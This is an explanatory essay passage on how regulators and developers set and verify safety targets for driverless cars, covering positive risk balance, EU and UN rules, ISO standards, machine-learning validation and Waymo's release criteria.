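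In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulators voted for two broader sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, due to take effect in January 2027. Both use the competent and careful driver as the standard. The draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply that standard.

That gives manufacturers a lot of discretion. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, which needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds covers 10 metres before braking and stops in time. One who takes 1.5 seconds covers 20 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, but a manufacturer that used the slower model could call the crash unavoidable.

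### Is a positive balance enough?

Absence of unreasonable risk means that no remaining risk is unacceptable by society's standards, whatever the average risk. Engineers disagree about how this criterion relates to a positive risk balance. In *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"*, Favarò (2021) argued that they disagree partly because a positive risk balance can be interpreted in two ways. Favarò thought the two interpretations could complement each other and that both fit within broader guidelines for assuring safety.

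Four years later, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo argued that a driverless car should be judged on both its statistics and its behaviour in individual situations. One of their twelve criteria for approving a release compares the car's predicted crash rate with a human benchmark. Others cover cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, and stopping where the car blocks traffic. They don't publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, so outsiders can't tell from the list how demanding Waymo's approval process is.

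Philosophically, the dispute is over whether a positive risk balance is sufficient, necessary or neither. It is easy to argue that it isn't sufficient. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine cars that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses, and no regulator would tolerate such cars for long.

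Whether a positive risk balance is necessary is harder to settle. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, think it is, and so did the German commission. That follows almost directly from the EU's definition, which counts any overall increase in risk over a careful driver as unreasonable. But a shuttle might move at walking pace around a car park where human drivers almost never hurt anyone. It might be slightly more dangerous than those drivers and still less dangerous than lightning, while carrying people who can't drive. Calling that risk unreasonable seems odd to me.

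According to Junietz and colleagues, each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet, but after five to ten years had the lowest rate of all. Regulators and passengers accepted those aircraft without a positive risk balance at the start, though probably without knowing it.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen's most practical objection is that nobody can measure net deaths in the early years. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million driverless miles. Waymo has since driven far more, but every new competitor starts with none.

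They also point out that every car in a fleet has the same driver, so a bad software update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once. RAND's formulas treat crashes as independent. If fatal crashes came in clusters of five, a tester would need about five times as many miles for the same confidence. A clean record would also be less reassuring, since the fleet might just not have had a bad update yet.

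A positive risk balance can also move risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. The net gain is 900 lives, but the pedestrians never chose to take part. A 2020 European Commission expert report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Checking this requires a separate count for each group, and because each count is smaller than the total, it takes more miles to get a reliable result. Waymo's pedestrian injury record shows no sign of risk shifting to pedestrians.

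A driverless car can have a lower death rate than the average vehicle because it has better safety equipment, even if it drives worse than a person would. Suppose its death rate is 10% lower, but the whole reduction comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car might be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Waymo's comparison with insurance claims for newer cars partly addresses the problem.

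Their legal objection concerns negligence. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, having saved other lives is no defence in court. They want the same rule for computer drivers, with the manufacturer responsible. American regulators already partly work this way. NHTSA usually orders or negotiates recalls over a specific dangerous behaviour, such as Tesla's software rolling through stop signs, rather than a car's total crash rate.

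On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, where their injury record is very good.

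Those incidents would add nothing to the crash rates in the weighted sum, yet the state acted on them. I don't think California simply overruled a good average, because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, the part of the ODD that the state restricted. A defender of positive risk balance could also argue that driving into a work zone predicts future deaths among road workers, so a proper forecast would have counted it. That is a fair reply, but it requires the forecast to include dangerous behaviour before anybody has been hurt, which crash statistics don't do.

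### The cost of waiting

Demanding more than a small improvement can also lead to more road deaths, because it delays the cars' release. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the miles study, and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated this effect in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled road deaths over several decades in hundreds of scenarios, which differ in how quickly the cars spread and improve.

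Early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. In some scenarios, it saved over half a million more lives.

A much simpler model, with invented inputs, shows where such savings come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars replace them at a steady pace over the 20 years after release. If released now, the cars start 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer after ten years. The alternative is to wait ten years and release them when they are 90% safer. Over the next 30 years, early release saves about 693,000 lives and waiting saves 360,000.

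Only 63,000 of the 333,000 extra lives are saved in the first ten years, while the cars are still improving. The other 270,000 are saved later, because early release gives the cars a ten-year head start in replacing human drivers. If cars released later spread faster because people trusted them more, much of the advantage would disappear.

Early release could also turn out worse than waiting. If a scandal in the second year led to a ten-year ban and the cars then had to start again, the total would be about 292,000. Junietz and colleagues also warn that a fatal crash in the first days could decide whether the public accepts the technology. Koopman and Widen cite survey research by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. However, the simple model assumes that the cars improve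 just as fast without being on the road. If they need real traffic to learn from, the total from waiting would be higher than the model estimates.

The argument would also justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, which its supporters may not want. If the cars in the simple model start out 10% more dangerous than people and become 90% safer after ten years, as before, early release still saves about 57,000 lives in that decade, though it causes about 33 extra deaths in the first year. By this reasoning, a positive risk balance isn't necessary at release. Koopman and Widen object to this trade because people on the road today bear a risk for the benefit of people in the future.

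Some supporters argue that the evidence is already good enough. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, discusses a New York Times op-ed in which a neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early. The comparison is reasonable for injuries on the streets where Waymo drives. It is weaker for deaths, and weaker still for other companies' cars, because Waymo's results don't show that those cars are safe.

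RAND's 10% threshold is also hard to verify, because showing an improvement of that size in deaths would take 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to rely on something other than a count of deaths to judge that cars were 10% safer before releasing them.

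## How is a target set and met for a car that drives by machine learning?

Deaths can't be counted in time to decide whether to release a car, so developers break the target for the whole vehicle into smaller ones they can test, down to how often the software may overlook a pedestrian. In Europe this process starts with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and derives its validation targets from them. It must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where this information is available.

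The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in 10 million hours, appears only in a footnote. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the car adds no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the annex containing the footnote, so the figure still stands.

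One death in 10 million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour, the average speed of RAND's hypothetical fleet. That is well under half the US rate of 1.09 for human drivers. Under the zero-failure formula, a fleet must drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. That is 750 million miles, or 34 years of driving for RAND's 100 cars. An hourly limit is stricter per mile at higher speeds. At 60 miles per hour, the same limit allows only 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles.

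### Which accident data?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objected to the draft regulation, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. It also warned against using old and aggregated data, because car parks could become more dangerous if a manufacturer based its target for a parking system on decades-old national figures for other kinds of vehicle. ETSC wanted targets to be based on recent data for the same service and area, to be stricter than today's safety level, and to count serious injuries as well as deaths.

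French figures show how much the choice of data matters. *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), by the French government's transport directorate, DGITM, divides the deaths in police accident records by the distance vehicles travelled on each type of road. The rates are averages over seven or eight years and include pedestrian deaths. DGITM doesn't give hourly rates because it considers average speeds too uncertain. The hourly rates in the last column below assume average speeds of 100, 70 and 15 kilometres per hour.

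| Type of traffic | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.15 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| National roads | 5.71 | 0.92 | 4.0 |
| Urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region | 39.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

If those speeds are about right, the EU's figure is close to the existing rate on French motorways but about a sixth of the rate for urban buses. The bus rate also depends on the years chosen, and for 2017 to 2019 alone it was a third lower than the eight-year average. Narrowing the data to smaller areas would soon leave no deaths to measure, since six of the 30 urban areas that DGITM examined had no fatal bus accident in eight years.

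In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the footnote only an example. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses. They say a manufacturer could set a stricter threshold to compensate for accident data that don't separate careful drivers from the rest. Where the data are too coarse, the manufacturer may propose expert judgement instead. This gives the manufacturer and the authority that reviews its case a lot of discretion.

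The rules for valet parking have since moved closer to ETSC's position. Under the 2026 amendment, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests, and the car must avoid colliding with anyone who crosses its path.

### From deaths per hour to missed pedestrians

A software engineer can't do much with a limit on deaths per hour. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, offers a way to translate it by splitting risk into factors:

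deaths per hour = E × H × U × S

E is exposure, the number of times per hour that the car is in a situation where a certain mistake could hurt someone. H is the probability that the car then makes that mistake, which the standard calls hazardous behaviour. U is the probability that nobody prevents the harm, and S is the probability that the harm is severe enough to count, in this case a death. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which applies the standard to AI-enabled driving, shows how to turn an acceptance criterion into an upper limit on H.

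Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that several definitions in ISO 21448 depend on the term "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines. They define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and stress that it includes doing nothing. In their example, a truck ahead has sheets of ice on its roof, and the automated driving system doesn't drop back because it can't perceive the load well enough.

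Here is an invented example of the calculation. A developer allots 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the EU's figure, to pedestrians whom the car fails to detect. Once in 100 hours, the car meets a pedestrian whom it must brake or steer to avoid, so E is 0.01. If it misses the pedestrian, there is a 50% chance that nobody prevents the collision, for instance by jumping back, and a 20% chance that the collision is fatal. Each miss therefore has a 10% chance of killing someone, and

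H = 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵.

The car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 critical encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

Waiting for those encounters on the road would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car against the EU's figure. The times are equal because misses are ten times as common as the deaths they cause, but the developer allows misses to cause only a tenth of the permitted deaths. The calculation saves time only because testers can stage, simulate or collect encounters without driving the 100 hours between them.

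The answer also depends on accurate inputs. If critical encounters are three times as frequent as the developer thinks, the permitted miss rate falls to one in 300,000. Putze and colleagues point out that exposure depends partly on the ADS itself. A car that slows down beside parked vans will have fewer critical encounters than the human drivers whose journeys supplied the data.

The method also doesn't cover how the developer should divide up the 10⁻⁷. Hardware failures, cyberattacks and every other kind of driving mistake need a share, and it would be prudent to reserve some for hazards nobody has thought of.

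### Would two detectors help?

Ciuffo and colleagues describe one approach, which is to split a failure into several smaller ones that must happen together. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The car overlooks a pedestrian only if both detectors miss. If their misses are independent, each detector can miss one pedestrian in 316 and the car will overlook only about one in 100,000, because 1/316 × 1/316 is about 1/100,000. Showing that a detector meets its rate takes about 950 encounters, instead of the 300,000 needed to show the car's rate directly.

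But if one detector also misses a tenth of what the other misses, the joint miss rate is one in 3,160, more than 30 times too high. This could happen if heavy fog blinds both sensors, or if both detectors were trained on data with too few people in wheelchairs.

Testing for independence directly takes as long as the original test. The developer has to show that when the cameras miss a pedestrian, the lidar misses no more than one time in 316. That takes about 950 camera misses, which means about 300,000 encounters if the cameras miss one pedestrian in 316. Engineers therefore save test time only if they have another good reason to believe that the detectors fail independently, such as how the sensors work.

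### What machine learning makes harder

Engineers can estimate a braking circuit's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. A neural network fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur on the road. Nobody can work out that rate by reading the network's millions of numerical weights.

Ordinary software has no failure rate of this kind either, but engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner list the lack of a design that humans can understand among the main sources of uncertainty about driverless cars.

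Existing standards don't provide the numbers to fill this gap. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that ISO 26262 sorts hazards into classes and prescribes measures for each class, but doesn't quantify how much those measures reduce risk. A developer could take every prescribed measure and still not know whether its detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 or one in 1,000.

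The errors also tend to cluster in unusual conditions, so a test can give the wrong result if its mix of conditions differs from the road's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector misses one pedestrian in a million in ordinary conditions but one in 500 in heavy rain at night. If 1% of real encounters happen in heavy rain at night, its overall miss rate is about twice the limit. The detector would have only a 0.2% chance of passing a test of 300,000 encounters without a miss if the test had the same mix as the road. If only 0.1% of the test encounters were in heavy rain at night, that chance would rise to 41%.

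Rare situations are even harder to cover because there may be so many kinds. Suppose 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation each occur once in 10 billion miles. A developer who records 100 million miles will see about ten of them. The other 990 will together occur about once every 10 million miles. If one in ten of those encounters kills someone, these situations alone make the car about as deadly as human drivers. Koopman and Wagner make the same argument about a test campaign that includes 10 billion simulated miles. Simulations built from 100 million recorded miles can easily leave out situations that the recordings missed.

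ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the older standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers deriving an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, making safety arguments for AI, and monitoring after release. It also treats choosing and checking training and test data as part of the safety work. It doesn't give a tolerable error rate, so the developer still has to calculate one.

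To turn that rate into a requirement for a detector, the developer has to specify how long a gap in detection counts as a miss, at what distance, and for which pedestrians. A detector that processes ten images a second has 50 chances to detect a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds. Losing the pedestrian in one image may be harmless, but losing them for a whole second may be fatal. The developer can't simply multiply the error rates for single images to get the chance of a longer gap, because a detector that fails on one image will probably fail on the next, which is almost identical.

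End-to-end driving models make it even harder to break down a target this way. They turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, sometimes without a separate pedestrian detector. The limit of one in 100,000 then has to apply to what the car does, such as whether it stops in time. Testers can still count failures in 300,000 encounters, but they can no longer divide the target between two detectors. They also lose an early warning, because a car might pass the test by stopping for the wrong reason, such as a shadow on the road.

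### What retraining does to old evidence

Developers regularly retrain their models, and retraining to fix one problem can change how the car behaves in unrelated situations. A model that gets better at detecting pedestrians in the rain might get worse at responding to cyclists at dusk. A successful test of 300,000 encounters, like a record of road miles, therefore strictly applies only to the version that passed it.

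The developer can run stored encounters again on the new version, which is much cheaper than repeating the road miles. But if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and the developer needs a simulator to predict how other road users would react. Encounters that developers add to the training data also stop being a fair test, because the model has learned from them.

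Road evidence for any single software version will be limited. At Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, a version that stayed in service for two months would cover about 35 million miles, less than 5% of the 750 million needed to show that it meets the EU's figure. The EU regulation requires cars to record which software version was running at each safety-relevant event, so investigators can at least tell the versions apart.

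### Adding up simulated risk

Developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal for the UN's global technical regulation requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Much of the evidence in a safety case can come from simulation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to turn simulated crashes into an estimate of risk on the road. Researchers first record ordinary driving and measure how often each kind of scenario occurs, such as another car cutting in, and how its speeds and distances vary. They then simulate the ADS in many versions of each scenario to find how often it crashes and how badly. To estimate the car's overall risk,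 they multiply each scenario's frequency (its exposure) by the probability and consequences of a crash, then add up the results over the whole ODD.

Weighting by exposure prevents the common mistake of judging safety by failure rates alone. A car that fails half of the hardest tests may still be very safe if the situations they test almost never happen, while a tiny failure rate in an everyday manoeuvre can kill many people.

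The estimate depends on a representative set of scenarios and a simulator that reproduces what the sensors would see. Neither is easy to establish for the rare situations that matter most, and running more simulations doesn't correct an error in the simulator. Ciuffo and colleagues also warn that simply adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because those risks mostly arise in unusual conditions. They recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments.

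*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ways to reduce road testing, using automatic emergency braking as its example. Several look promising, but all have serious shortcomings, and none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's twelve release criteria also mix numbers with judgement. According to Favarò and colleagues, the predicted crash rate combines real crashes with simulations of how crashes and near misses would have turned out. The data come from the new version and from earlier ones that Waymo still considers relevant. Another criterion covers situations that could cause severe injuries, and is measured partly by how often engineers still discover new situations of this kind.

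Waymo doesn't combine the results into a single risk figure, because Favarò and colleagues say this "is not currently achievable". The engineers responsible for each method report their findings, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

The board can also approve a release with limits on weather, cities or total mileage, and introduce it gradually. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, because even a version ten times as deadly as human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths in its first million miles. But the process relies on data from old versions still applying to the new one, and on people inside the company stopping a release when the evidence is poor. Outsiders can't check either condition from the criteria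 alone.

### Releasing a car before the evidence is complete

In their "positive trust balance" approach, Koopman and Wagner assume that nobody will have conclusive evidence on release day that a car is safe enough. Under this approach, developers should expect the car to be safe enough but admit that the true risk could be unacceptable. Koopman and Wagner note that Kalra and Groves, in their RAND study of the harm caused by delaying release, assumed that everyone knows exactly how safe a car is when it is released.

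To justify a release despite this uncertainty, they require as much testing as feasible, sound engineering, monitoring on the road, and a company culture that puts safety first. The monitoring must cover near misses and other warning signs so that the company can act before deaths accumulate. They reject the excuse that a later update will fix a poor release.

The pedestrian example shows why counting near misses is useful. Suppose 3,000 cars drive around the clock, or about 26 million hours a year. If they meet the target, they will miss between two and three pedestrians a year. If they are ten times worse, they will miss about four in the first two months. A fleet that met the target would have only about a 0.1% chance of missing that many so soon, so the company would know that something was wrong. The expected number of deaths by then would be 0.4, far fewer than if the company had waited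 for a pattern in fatal crashes.

This works only if the company finds out about the misses. If none of a car's detectors picks up a pedestrian, the car doesn't record the miss, and the company learns of it only if the car hits the pedestrian or somebody reports a close call. Monitoring is therefore weakest for failures that affect every detector at once, which are also the failures that make it risky to assume two detectors are independent.
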